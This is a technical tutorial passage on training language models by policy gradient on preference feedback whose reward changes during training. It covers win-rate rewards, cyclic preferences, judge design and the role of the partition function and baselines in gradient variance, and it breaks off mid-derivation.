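# Training language models by policy gradient on changing preference feedback: sampling, variance and tuning

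## Preference training by policy gradient, and the case against scaling it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such comparisons to adjust the model so that it gives the preferred kind of answer more often. The rater may be a person or another language model; the mathematics is the same. Developers apply RLHF after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate example answers.

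RLHF became popular through policy-gradient methods, above all proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), Rosset, Cheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued that such updates scale badly when an answer's score depends on the model being trained, because the score then shifts as the model improves. Following their one-paragraph argument requires a good deal of background, starting with what a language model is in reinforcement learning terms.

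### From comparisons to a reward

The input to the model is a prompt, x, and the output is a response, y. Both are strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces a response one token at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

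The distribution π is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Here one action is one complete response. Drawing a response from π is easy, and so is computing the probability of a given response, but listing every possible response is infeasible. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of the Llama 3 model as 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different responses of just ten tokens. Any sum over all responses therefore has to be estimated from samples, which causes much of the trouble discussed below.

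Raters supply comparisons. Write P(y ≻ y' | x) for the probability that a rater prefers y to y' as a response to x; this is the *preference function*. The usual way to turn it into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that each response has a single number attached to it, its reward r(x,y), and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

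One can derive the formula by imagining a rater who perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The rater is equally likely to pick either response when their rewards are equal, and almost certain to pick the one with the higher reward when the gap is large. The trainer fits a reward model by looking for the function r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

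*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the model assumes. If three responses have rewards 0, log 2 and log 9, the second beats the first with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 9/10. The third must then beat the second with probability 9/11, whatever the raters think, because the three pairwise probabilities depend on only two independent differences in reward.

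### The objective and its gradient

With a reward in hand, the trainer looks for a policy that earns a lot of it without straying far from where training began. The standard objective is

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The *reference policy* π_ref is a fixed model, normally the one that training starts from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here means the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty is needed because the reward is only a fitted approximation, and a policy that maximizes it without a penalty finds poor responses that score highly. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward.

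There is an exact formula for the optimum, but it contains a partition function, a sum over every possible response, so trainers climb towards the optimum in small steps instead. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y|x) · r(x,y). Its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters, is the sum of ∇π(y|x) · r(x,y). That is still a sum over 10⁵¹ or more terms. But ∇π = π · ∇log π, by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the substitution turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

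gradient of expected reward = average over y ~ π of r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)

Because the objective is an average over the model's responses, its gradient can be estimated by sampling. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the response's reward. Subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from each sample's reward gives the correct KL penalty on average.

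Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the good one. At even odds, the true gradient of the expected reward is 1/4. A single sample gives an estimate of 1/2 if the good response comes up and 0 if the bad one does, so the estimate is correct on average, but each sample is off by 1/4. Real training has the same problem with billions of parameters, and it averages over a batch to reduce the noise.

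### One step of PPO

PPO adds several parts to this core. A step begins with sampling: the trainer takes a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates a response to each. The reward model then scores the finished responses, while the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. Next comes the *critic*, a further network that predicts, at each token, how much reward to expect from that point on. The *advantage* is the reward that arrived minus the reward that the critic predicted, so a positive advantage marks a response that did better than expected. (Practical systems use a smoothed version of this difference, token by token.)

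The policy changes only at this stage. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction since sampling, the clipped objective no longer pushes it further. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is common to take one to four gradient steps on each batch. The trainer also corrects the critic using the observed rewards. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

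Preference training by policy gradient uses four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. Each may be as large as a language model. Normally, only the policy and the critic change during training. Because the reward model doesn't change, the critic has a fixed reward scale to learn.

### Why one score may not be enough

A fixed reward cannot represent cyclic majority preferences, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₃, y₁, y₂. Each rater is consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁. A reward that agreed with these majorities would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three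 responses the same reward, so it predicts even odds for every pair when the true odds are two to one.

In such a cycle, small differences in group size can decide which response the policy gives. Munos and colleagues analyse a case in which one group of raters is very slightly smaller than the other two. The fitted reward is then slightly higher for one response than for the rest, and a policy that maximises the reward gives that response every time. If the group is very slightly larger instead, the policy switches entirely to a different response. Munos and colleagues recommend aiming for the *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In their example it mixes the three responses in nearly equal shares, and the shares change only slightly when the group sizes do. The minimax winner is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce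 the preferred response.

Cycles are also the only thing that can go wrong, in one sense. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving exact ties aside, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. (Bradley-Terry can fail sooner, because it fixes the size of each majority as well as its direction.)

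It is less clear how often cycles occur. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of raters over three responses and found cycles in about 6% of them. They also prove that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, if raters draw their rankings independently from a standard random model. But a cycle need not matter much if one response beats all the others. In one of their own examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so a reward that ranked the fourth highest would lead to the right policy. They reply that such an overall winner also becomes rare as the number of responses grows, although much more slowly. With three raters, the probability of having one falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

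Those results concern random rankings. Measured rates of cycles in the judgements of language models are lower than the theorem might suggest. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers, reports cyclic judgements at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels, and a higher rate for a weaker judge than for a stronger one, which suggests that many of these cycles are mistakes rather than real disagreement about values. Each of these rates comes from a single judge, however, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think preferences pooled across many people are unlikely to be free of cycles. The three groups above show how easily pooling can produce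 one. Still, the case against a single score seems stronger in theory than in the measured rates.

Swamy and colleagues also propose replacing the fixed reward with a *win-rate reward*. Their method samples several responses from the current policy, has the judge compare them with one another, and rewards each response with the share of comparisons it wins. This reward does not require preferences to be consistent, and they prove that suitable training on it approaches the minimax winner, at least when one averages the policies from all rounds. However, the reward for the same response from the same judge now changes with the policy. In the earlier example with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9, the middle response wins 2/3 of the time against a policy that always gives the worst response, but only 2/11 of the time against one that has learned to give the best.

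### The argument of Rosset and colleagues

Rosset and colleagues start from an ideal update, which takes the current policy and its win-rate rewards, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/η), and divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller η allows a larger step. Policy-gradient training pushes the model towards this target by minimising the reverse KL divergence from model to target. Rosset and colleagues use "PPO" for any method that maximises a reward less a KL penalty. Their reasoning does not depend on PPO's clipped step, so it would apply equally to REINFORCE. They make four claims about this approach, which need separate assessment because some could be true even if others are false.

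The update needs on-policy samples, meaning responses from the current policy, because the gradient is an average over the policy's own responses. In the two-response example, samples from an older policy that gave the good response one time in five would give an average gradient of 0.1 instead of the true 0.25. Corrections for this exist, but without one the model must generate new text, token by token, each time it changes.

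They also claim that ignoring the partition function Z(x) can make the gradient noisy. Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, so leaving it out changes neither the best policy nor the average gradient. But it does change the number that multiplies each sample, which may change the variance of the gradient estimates. How high that variance is in practice is disputed. Zeng and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that in fine-tuning language models it is not high enough to justify an algorithm as conservative as PPO.

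The usual remedy for the noise is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the reward. The argument here is that a baseline brings back the need for on-policy estimation. A baseline that estimates the current policy's expected reward, as a critic is meant to, goes out of date whenever the policy changes. Not every baseline depends on the policy, though. Munos and colleagues subtract a constant 1/2 and train no critic.

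The last claim is that when the reward changes from round to round, the trainer has to update policy, baseline and reward together, online. The critic's target then changes both because the policy produces different responses and because the same responses earn different scores. The trainer could instead fix the reward for many policy steps before updating it, but this creates an inner and an outer loop running at different speeds, and Rosset and colleagues expect such schemes to be unstable and to need complex tuning. To follow their theory, Munos and colleagues would have had to take several gradient steps against a fixed opponent, but in their experiments they updated the opponent after each step.

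Only this last difficulty is peculiar to a moving reward. The need for fresh samples, the noise and the baseline are all present in ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model, and developers have dealt with them since the first chat assistants. If policy gradients do scale worse on win rates than on fixed rewards, the main reason must be how a changing reward interacts with the other three. Rosset and colleagues assert that these challenges "have hindered the scalability" of earlier algorithms, but they give no measurement in the passage. They are also cautious in places, writing that ignoring Z(x) "could" lead to high variance, which "usually" suggests a baseline.

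Rosset and colleagues propose Direct Nash Optimization, which replaces the policy gradient with a regression on pairs of responses, in which Z(x) cancels. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey about a dozen methods that treat preference training as a two-player game, and note that many of them replace explicit estimates of the win rate with regression-style objectives. The popularity of regression is only weak evidence for the case against policy gradients, though. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. Three rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, but these were single runs, and GPT-4o was both the teacher in training and the judge in evaluation.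 The practical version also samples large batches from the current policy, so it reduces the need for fresh responses but doesn't remove it. Neither Rosset and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues ran PPO on a moving reward for comparison. The following sections test the four claims against evidence from elsewhere.

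## How comparisons become a reward that changes during training

A judge that compares two responses gives a verdict on the pair, but a policy gradient needs a number for each response. The win-rate reward supplies that number. At update t, when the policy is π_t, the reward of a response y to a prompt x is its chance of beating a response drawn from that policy:

r_t(x,y) = average over y' ~ π_t of P(y ≻ y' | x)

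The trainer estimates this average from K responses per prompt. Each response's reward is the fraction of comparisons it wins against the others, as in the method of Swamy and colleagues. If the judge returns probabilities instead of verdicts, the reward is the average of the response's win probabilities.

With only a few possible responses, one can compute the reward exactly. Take a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and count a tie as half a win. Rock ties with rock, loses to paper and beats scissors, so its reward is 0.5 · ½ + 0.3 · 0 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.45. The same sum gives 0.65 for paper and 0.40 for scissors, so a gradient step makes paper more likely. Suppose training continues until rock and paper have swapped probabilities. The rewards are then 0.35 for rock, 0.55 for paper and 0.60 for scissors. Scissors has gone from worst to best under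 the same rules because the policy now plays more paper.

### The average is always one half

The first set of rewards, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, averages 0.5 · 0.45 + 0.3 · 0.65 + 0.2 · 0.40 = 0.5. The second set also averages 0.5, and so does every other set in self-play. The policy-weighted average of r_t is the average probability A that y beats y' when both responses are drawn independently from the same policy. The two draws are interchangeable, so A is also the average probability that y' wins. The two probabilities add up to 1 for any pair, so 2A = 1 and A = 0.5.

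The same symmetry explains why self-play needs only one network, even though the game is between two policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if both players start out equal and follow the same algorithm, they receive the same updates and stay equal, so training one of them is enough.

The identity also holds exactly within a batch. Comparing every pair among K responses produces K(K−1)/2 wins, one per comparison, and each response takes part in K−1 comparisons, so the average score is one half whatever the verdicts are. This requires only that the verdict on a pair not depend on which response the judge reads first. Judges based on language models often favour one position, so many trainers ask for verdicts in both orders and average them, which removes the dependence on order.

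A policy's average reward against itself is one half whether training improves it or makes it worse, so this average doesn't measure progress. Measuring progress requires comparing the policy with a fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, call this opponent the anchor and define a model's win rate only relative to an anchor.

A second consequence is that the trainer doesn't need to re-estimate a baseline for whole responses as the reward changes, because the current policy's expected win rate is one half at every update. Rosset and colleagues say the trainer must keep re-estimating it, but only a critic that predicts reward partway through a response still has a changing target. The section on baselines covers this.

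### Seventy raters against thirty

A case with two responses will be useful throughout. Out of 100 raters, 70 prefer response a to response b, so P(a ≻ b) = 0.7. If the policy gives each response half the time, a wins 0.5 · ½ + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.6 of its comparisons and b wins 0.4. If the policy gives a with probability p, the rewards are

r(a) = 0.7 − 0.2p and r(b) = 0.5 − 0.2p

As the policy learns to give a, both rewards fall. At p = 0.9 they are 0.52 and 0.32. But the gap between them is 0.2 at every p, and the gap determines the direction and size of the average policy update. The rewards change at every update, but since both change by the same amount, this doesn't affect the update on average.

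With three or more responses the gaps can change too. How much this matters depends on the preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a response with a higher underlying score has a better chance against every opponent, so it has the higher win rate whatever the policy is. The gaps grow and shrink but the order never changes. Zhang and Ranganath prove a matching result about the goal of training: under Bradley-Terry, the policy that maximises the win rate against one anchor maximises it against all of them. Rock, paper, scissors violates the model, and there the order itself changes. A moving opponent can therefore send the policy in a new direction only where a single score fails to describe the preferences, which the measured rates of cycles suggest is a minority of cases. (The section on moving targets deals with the circling that can follow.)

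### Opponents that move at different speeds

The definition above updates the opponent after every step, but trainers often update it less frequently. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, train in three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. The policy at the start of each round generates all of that round's responses, and the win rates among them stay fixed until the next round, so the reward changes only twice during training. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, use a weighted mixture of past policies as the opponent because, they argue, training against a single opponent leads to oscillation. Their convergence proof covers players that share the same judge, but not a version with several different judges.

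One can also keep the opponent fixed, so that a given response has the same reward throughout training and the average reward can rise above one half. But a fixed opponent makes it harder to distinguish between good responses as the policy improves. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, the opponent's responses have score 0, and the policy has improved until its responses score 4 or 5. These beat the opponent 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, a difference of only about one percentage point. Compared directly, the better response wins 73% of the time. An opponent that improves along with the policy keeps the comparisons informative, so Swamy and colleagues describe the changing reward as a kind of curriculum. A fixed opponent also changes the goal when preferences are cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock is to always play paper, which is far from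 the minimax winner.

However, the choice of opponent may matter less than how well the objective is optimised. Zhang and Ranganath compared methods that maximise some form of win rate and found that they did worse in practice than in theory because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted the final result better than the choices that distinguish one win-rate objective from another. This supports the general complaint of Rosset and colleagues, but it does not show that the moving opponent is the cause.

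### Judges that change

The reward model can also change during training. In ordinary RLHF it learns from comparisons between responses of an early policy. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. The usual remedy, described in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is to collect new human feedback on the updated policy's responses and refine the reward model with it.

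Swamy and colleagues give some evidence that updating the reward during training improves results. They trained simulated robots on comparisons of their movements, using either win rates or a continuously refitted reward model as the reward. Performance consistently declined when they froze the reward model partway through. They also stored past trajectories for reuse, and rescoring these with the latest reward model worked better than keeping their original scores. Both results come from control tasks in which artificial raters could easily supply new comparisons. With human raters, each refit requires another round of labelling.

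Continuously refitting the reward model makes training on it similar to training on win rates, because a Bradley-Terry model that learns only from fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses tends to rank them by win rate. Swamy and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF might therefore reach the minimax winner on average if the trainer refits often enough. It did not in their experiment with three groups of raters and three options, where the policy trained on the reward model typically ended up choosing a single option. The policy trained on win rates learned almost exactly the right mixture.

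Some judges score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which the trainer can change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts with rubrics written by people and, during training, adds criteria that a language model derives by comparing pairs of responses. Many of the added criteria reward evidence or practicality, and some are meant to prevent gaming, such as one that requires a response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". A long list of details that earned full marks early in training can lose marks once that criterion is added. Unlike a change of opponent, a change to the rubric responds to a fault that a person or model has noticed.

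A trainer can also plan the change in advance. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's preference into a part that a single score can express and a cyclic remainder. Training starts with the first part and gradually adds the second, so that the policy learns what is broadly good before it is trained on the cyclic part. The paper's best model wins 44.75% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and it beats models trained with Wu and colleagues' method. But the two methods differ in both judge and schedule, so we cannot tell from this result how much the schedule contributes.

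### Shifting weight between groups of raters

Even with a fixed opponent and fixed raters, the reward moves if the trainer changes how much each rater counts. The usual motive is fairness to minorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits a separate reward function for each group of raters and looks for the policy that does best by whichever group is worst off:

maximise over π: (smallest group's-eye expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

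Here "smallest" refers to the lowest expected reward, not the number of raters in the group. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory.

In the 70/30 case, suppose the majority gets reward 1 from a and 0 from b, and the minority the reverse. If the policy gives a with probability 0.7, the majority's expected reward is 0.7 and the minority's is 0.3. The minority is worse off, so its rewards drive the update and b becomes more likely. Once b's probability exceeds 0.5, the majority is worse off and the update favours a. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, training settles where they are equally likely. Win-rate training without a KL penalty would have moved all the way to a, because a's win rate is always 0.2 higher than b's. The drawback of the egalitarian approach is that the reward flips from one extreme to the other when the policy crosses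 the midpoint, a more abrupt change than any the moving opponent produces in this example.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same worst-case idea to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. In experiments on synthetic data, this left the worst-off group with a clearly lower loss than importance sampling, which gives extra weight to groups with little data. The difference was especially large when the groups were uneven. Importance sampling corrects for the size of a group but not for how hard its preferences are to learn. A later proposal, *MPO* (2025), cites practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and moves the mixing of preferences to a post-processing step, so the weights no longer have to change while a policy is learning from them.

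### Counting comparisons

A reward model scores K responses in K passes. Comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2 judgements, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. With one order per pair, K = 2 requires only one judgement per prompt, but K = 16 requires 120, and the judge may be a larger model than the one being trained.

Fewer comparisons mean noisier rewards. If the judge returns only verdicts, a response with a true win rate of 0.6 gets an estimate that is typically off by about 0.24 with four opponents and 0.13 with fifteen. The gap that the policy has to detect in the 70/30 case is 0.2. (How this noise passes into the gradient is a matter for the next section but one.)

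Swamy and colleagues use a queue so that the policy needs to produce only one new trajectory per reward. They keep the last 10 to 100 trajectories, score each new one by its win rate against the queue, then add it and drop the oldest. This works because all the trajectories attempt the same task, such as making a simulated robot run. A language model gets a different prompt each time, and answers to different prompts, such as a soup recipe and a geometry proof, can't be meaningfully compared. A separate queue for each prompt would hardly help, because training returns to a given prompt rarely if at all, and any stored answers would come from a much older policy. The policy therefore has to generate at least two responses to each prompt before any of them can be scored. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback compared with reward models.

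Wu and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt, used a small judge called PairRM to pick the best and the worst, and trained on those two. They then varied the number of responses used to estimate the win rate. They list values of 2, 3 and 5 but report results only for 2 and 5. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Round | K = 2 | K = 5 |
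|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 24.79 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 26.89 |
| 3 | 28.26 | 28.53 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to noise in the win rate. By the last round, the length-adjusted difference is about a quarter of a point on a test of 805 prompts, well within sampling error. Without the adjustment, K = 5 leads 31.02 to 28.22, but it also produces longer answers, which the judge tends to favour.

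This does not show that two responses are enough. In both conditions the policy generated five, and PairRM compared all five to choose the pair. The experiment varied only the precision of the number attached to each response after that choice, and most of the information may lie in the choice. Nor is noise the only thing that differs. Wu and colleagues count each response's comparison with itself as half a win, which pulls every estimate towards one half. A response that always wins gets 0.75 when K = 2 and 0.9 when K = 5, so the smaller K also means gentler updates. (Tsai and colleagues tested K as well, in their replication of Direct Nash Optimization, which a later section covers.)

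### Pairwise judging at scale

Developers of large models have tried several ways to reduce the number of judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training on 128 prompts per step with 16 responses to each. Comparing every pair of responses to each prompt would have required 15,360 judgements per step from a judge with 235 billion parameters that generates long reasoning before it answers. NVIDIA instead arranged the 16 responses in a circle and compared each with the next. This takes 16 judgements per prompt, or 2,048 per step, and every response appears once in first position and once in second.

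Counting wins against only two opponents gives little information about a response. A response that would beat nine of the other fifteen should score 0.6, but with two neighbours chosen at random, it scores 1 about 34% of the time, 0.5 about 51% of the time and 0 about 14% of the time. NVIDIA's judge also rates the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The reward is the average of a response's two ratings, and a separate ranking score only breaks ties. This makes the reward a hybrid of a win rate and an ordinary reward. Both responses in a pair can get high ratings, so the average reward is not fixed at one half, as the average win rate is, and can rise as the policy improves. But a rating still depends partly on which neighbour the judge saw beside the response.

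The same report describes another reward that changes with the policy. Training made the model's reasoning much longer, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for short reasoning, measured relative to the shortest and longest reasoning among the 16 responses. If the lengths range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a response with 3,000 tokens of reasoning is in the middle. If the policy later produces nothing longer than 3,000 tokens, the same response gets the largest penalty in its group. This bonus and extra bonuses for the shortest good responses together reduced verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy.

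*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, follows a similar recipe but compares all pairs of responses to get a high-quality signal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes both an exhaustive scheme and one that needs fewer judgements, in which the trainer picks one response at random as the pivot and compares all the others with it, in both orders. If the judge returns only verdicts and the pivot happens to be the worst response, all the others win and the rewards do not distinguish between them. Comparing each response with a fixed opponent would take only one judgement per response, but the comparisons become less informative as the policy improves.

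| Design | Judgements per prompt | For K = 16 | Opponents per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, one order | K(K−1)/2 | 120 | 15 |
| All pairs, both orders | K(K−1) | 240 | 15 |
| Pivot, both orders | 2(K−1) | 30 | 1 (15 for the pivot) |
| Circle | K | 16 | 2 |
| Fixed opponent, one order | K | 16 | 1 |

A different kind of judge could make the choice unnecessary. PairRM reads both responses together, so each pair needs its own pass through the network. The models that Huang and colleagues discuss read each response once and turn it into a vector, so the number of passes for K responses grows with K rather than K². A simple formula then gives a preference score for any pair, and the score changes sign when the two responses swap places. These models can represent cyclic preferences. For example, if three vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the score of one against another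 is the sine of the angle between them, measured in a fixed direction, then each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 0.70, and the last beats the first with the same probability.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles of such vectors allow no further response that beats every member. They therefore add an ordinary scalar reward, which can make one response beat the whole cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges agree with known preferences, the combination improved modestly on the earlier models, by 1.23% for a judge built on a 2-billion-parameter model.

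### Judges that are too sure

More comparisons reduce random error but not the judge's systematic errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, examined how PairRM compares responses that mean nearly the same thing. Each response should have about an even chance of being preferred, but PairRM often gave one a probability close to 1, even when a separate model scored their similarity in meaning above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The policy then receives a strong training signal to distinguish two answers that hardly differ. This problem probably grows during training, because a policy that concentrates on fewer kinds of response will produce more near-duplicates.

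Their correction shrinks the judge's preference in proportion to the similarity S of the two responses:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) · (estimated win rate − ½)

If S = 0.9 and the judge gives a win rate of 0.95, the corrected value is 0.545. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the corrected probabilities for a pair still add up to one, and the average win rate in self-play is still one half. Chen and colleagues also add a term to the training loss that pushes apart the network's internal representations of the two responses.

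They tested both changes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same prompts and judge as Wu and colleagues. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.79% for the original method, 46.16% with the corrected win rates alone, and 47.46% with both changes. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, the original method fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first round and the third, while the corrected one rose from 30.0 to 31.5. Chen and colleagues call the 1.2-point drop a "severe performance collapse", which is a strong description for a change of that size. By the third round, the corrected method scored higher on both benchmarks, but the gains were small.

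Treating similarity of meaning as similarity of quality is also risky. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may be identical except for the last digit, which makes one of them wrong. A similarity model would probably rate them as almost identical, and the correction would then suppress the judge's preference in a case where high confidence was justified.

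## The exact update and its partition function

With a win rate for each response, the trainer still has to decide how far to move the policy. If the win rates stay fixed for one update, there is an exact answer, the ideal update from the argument of Rosset and colleagues:

π\*(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x,y)/η) / Z_t(x)

Z_t(x) = sum over all y of π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x,y)/η)

Here π\* is the target for the next policy, and Z_t(x) is the partition function.

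In the earlier case of seventy raters against thirty, with the policy at even odds, the win rates are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. With η = 0.1, the unnormalized weights are 0.5 · e⁶ ≈ 201.7 for a and 0.5 · e⁴ ≈ 27.3 for b. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 229, gives probabilities of 0.881 for a and 0.119 for b. With η = 1, the probability of a rises only to 0.55.

This update is a step of *mirror descent*. *Policy as Data* (2026) explains that mirror descent replaces the ordinary straight-line distance between two points with a measure that suits the space. For probability distributions, that measure is usually the KL divergence. The step adds r/η to each log-probability and then renormalises, so adding the same number to every reward changes Z but not the resulting policy.

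Among all policies, π\* maximises the expected reward minus η · KL(π ‖ π_t), a penalty for moving away from the previous policy π_t. In the example, π\* has an expected reward of 0.576 and a penalty of 0.033, so it scores 0.543. The previous policy has no penalty and scores 0.5. Rosset and colleagues use this comparison to show that π\* beats π_t with probability at least ½ + η · KL(π\* ‖ π_t). In the example, this lower bound is 0.533 and the actual win rate is 0.576.

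*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reward never changes, the expected reward after t exact steps falls short of the maximum by at most η · log(1/p₀)/t, where p₀ is the starting policy's probability of giving a best response. If p₀ = 0.001 and η = 0.1, ten steps bring the expected reward within 0.07 of the maximum. If the reward is a win rate that changes during training, each exact step still produces a policy that beats the previous one. But if preferences are cyclic, a series of these wins can lead back to the policy it started from.

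### From reverse KL to the PPO objective

A trainer cannot apply the formula directly. Computing Z means summing over every possible response, and the model's parameters are shared, so nobody can set the probability of one response without disturbing the others. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters to bring the model π close to π\*, as measured by the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π\*) = average over y ~ π of [log π(y|x) − log π\*(y|x)]

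Taking the logarithm of the exact update gives log π\* = log π_t + r_t/η − log Z_t. Substituting this, and moving log Z_t outside the average because it is the same for every response, gives

KL(π ‖ π\*) = average over y ~ π of [log(π/π_t) − r_t/η] + log Z_t

Multiplying both sides by −η turns the problem into a maximisation:

−η · KL(π ‖ π\*) = average over y ~ π of [r_t − η · log(π/π_t)] − η log Z_t

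The last term is fixed during the step because it depends only on the old policy, its rewards and η. Only the average depends on π, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the expected reward minus η · KL(π ‖ π_t), which Rosset and colleagues call the PPO objective. The left side is at most zero and reaches zero when π = π\*, so the maximum value of the objective is η log Z_t, which is 0.543 in the example.

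Rosset and colleagues write ηZ_t where they mean η log Z_t, both in their derivation and in their definition of the reward implied by a policy. The error doesn't affect their results, because the term drops out either way, but it would matter to anyone who subtracted the printed term from the rewards. In the example, ηZ is 22.9, while the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### What leaving out Z does to the noise

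The gradient of the objective is an average, over the policy's own responses, of ∇log π(y|x) multiplied by a weight:

weight = r_t(x,y) − η · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − c

The number c can be anything that does not depend on the response. It adds −c times the average of ∇log π to the expected gradient, and that average is the sum of ∇π over all responses. Since the probabilities always add up to one, their gradients add up to zero. So c has no effect on the expected gradient, whether we keep the partition function (c = η log Z) or ignore it (c = 0).

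The choice of c does affect the noise. Rearranging the exact update shows that when the policy has reached the target, the reward minus the KL term equals η log Z for every response. With c = η log Z, every weight is then zero, and so is every sample's gradient. With c = 0, every weight is 0.543, so the samples still move the parameters, and their gradients cancel only on average.

The table gives the standard deviation of a single sample's gradient in the two-response example, when the parameter is the log-odds of a. The true gradient is 0.05 at the start of the step, where π = π_t, and zero at the target.

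| Number subtracted (c) | Noise at the start | Noise at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.176 |
| Mean reward, 0.5 | 0 | 0.014 |
| η log Z, 0.543 | 0.022 | 0 |

If nothing is subtracted from the reward, a single-sample estimate at the start is off by five times the true gradient, so Rosset and colleagues are right that ignoring Z can raise the variance. But subtracting the mean reward removes almost all of that noise, and the mean is far easier to estimate than Z. The example somewhat overstates this benefit, because with more than two responses no single number removes all the noise at the start. Still, most of the added variance comes from subtracting nothing, which hardly any trainer does.

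At the start of the step, the mean reward is a better baseline than η log Z, as the table shows. Wu and colleagues call η log Z "the best possible baseline", which is correct at the target. The average value of the reward minus the KL term is 0.5 when the step begins and rises to 0.543 as the policy approaches the target, so a good choice of c rises with it. If the policy makes only a small part of the full step, c should stay close to the mean reward.

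### Why Z is hard to estimate

The gap between the two has an exact expression. Averaging the logarithm of the exact update over responses from the old policy gives

η log Z = mean reward + η · KL(π_t ‖ π\*)

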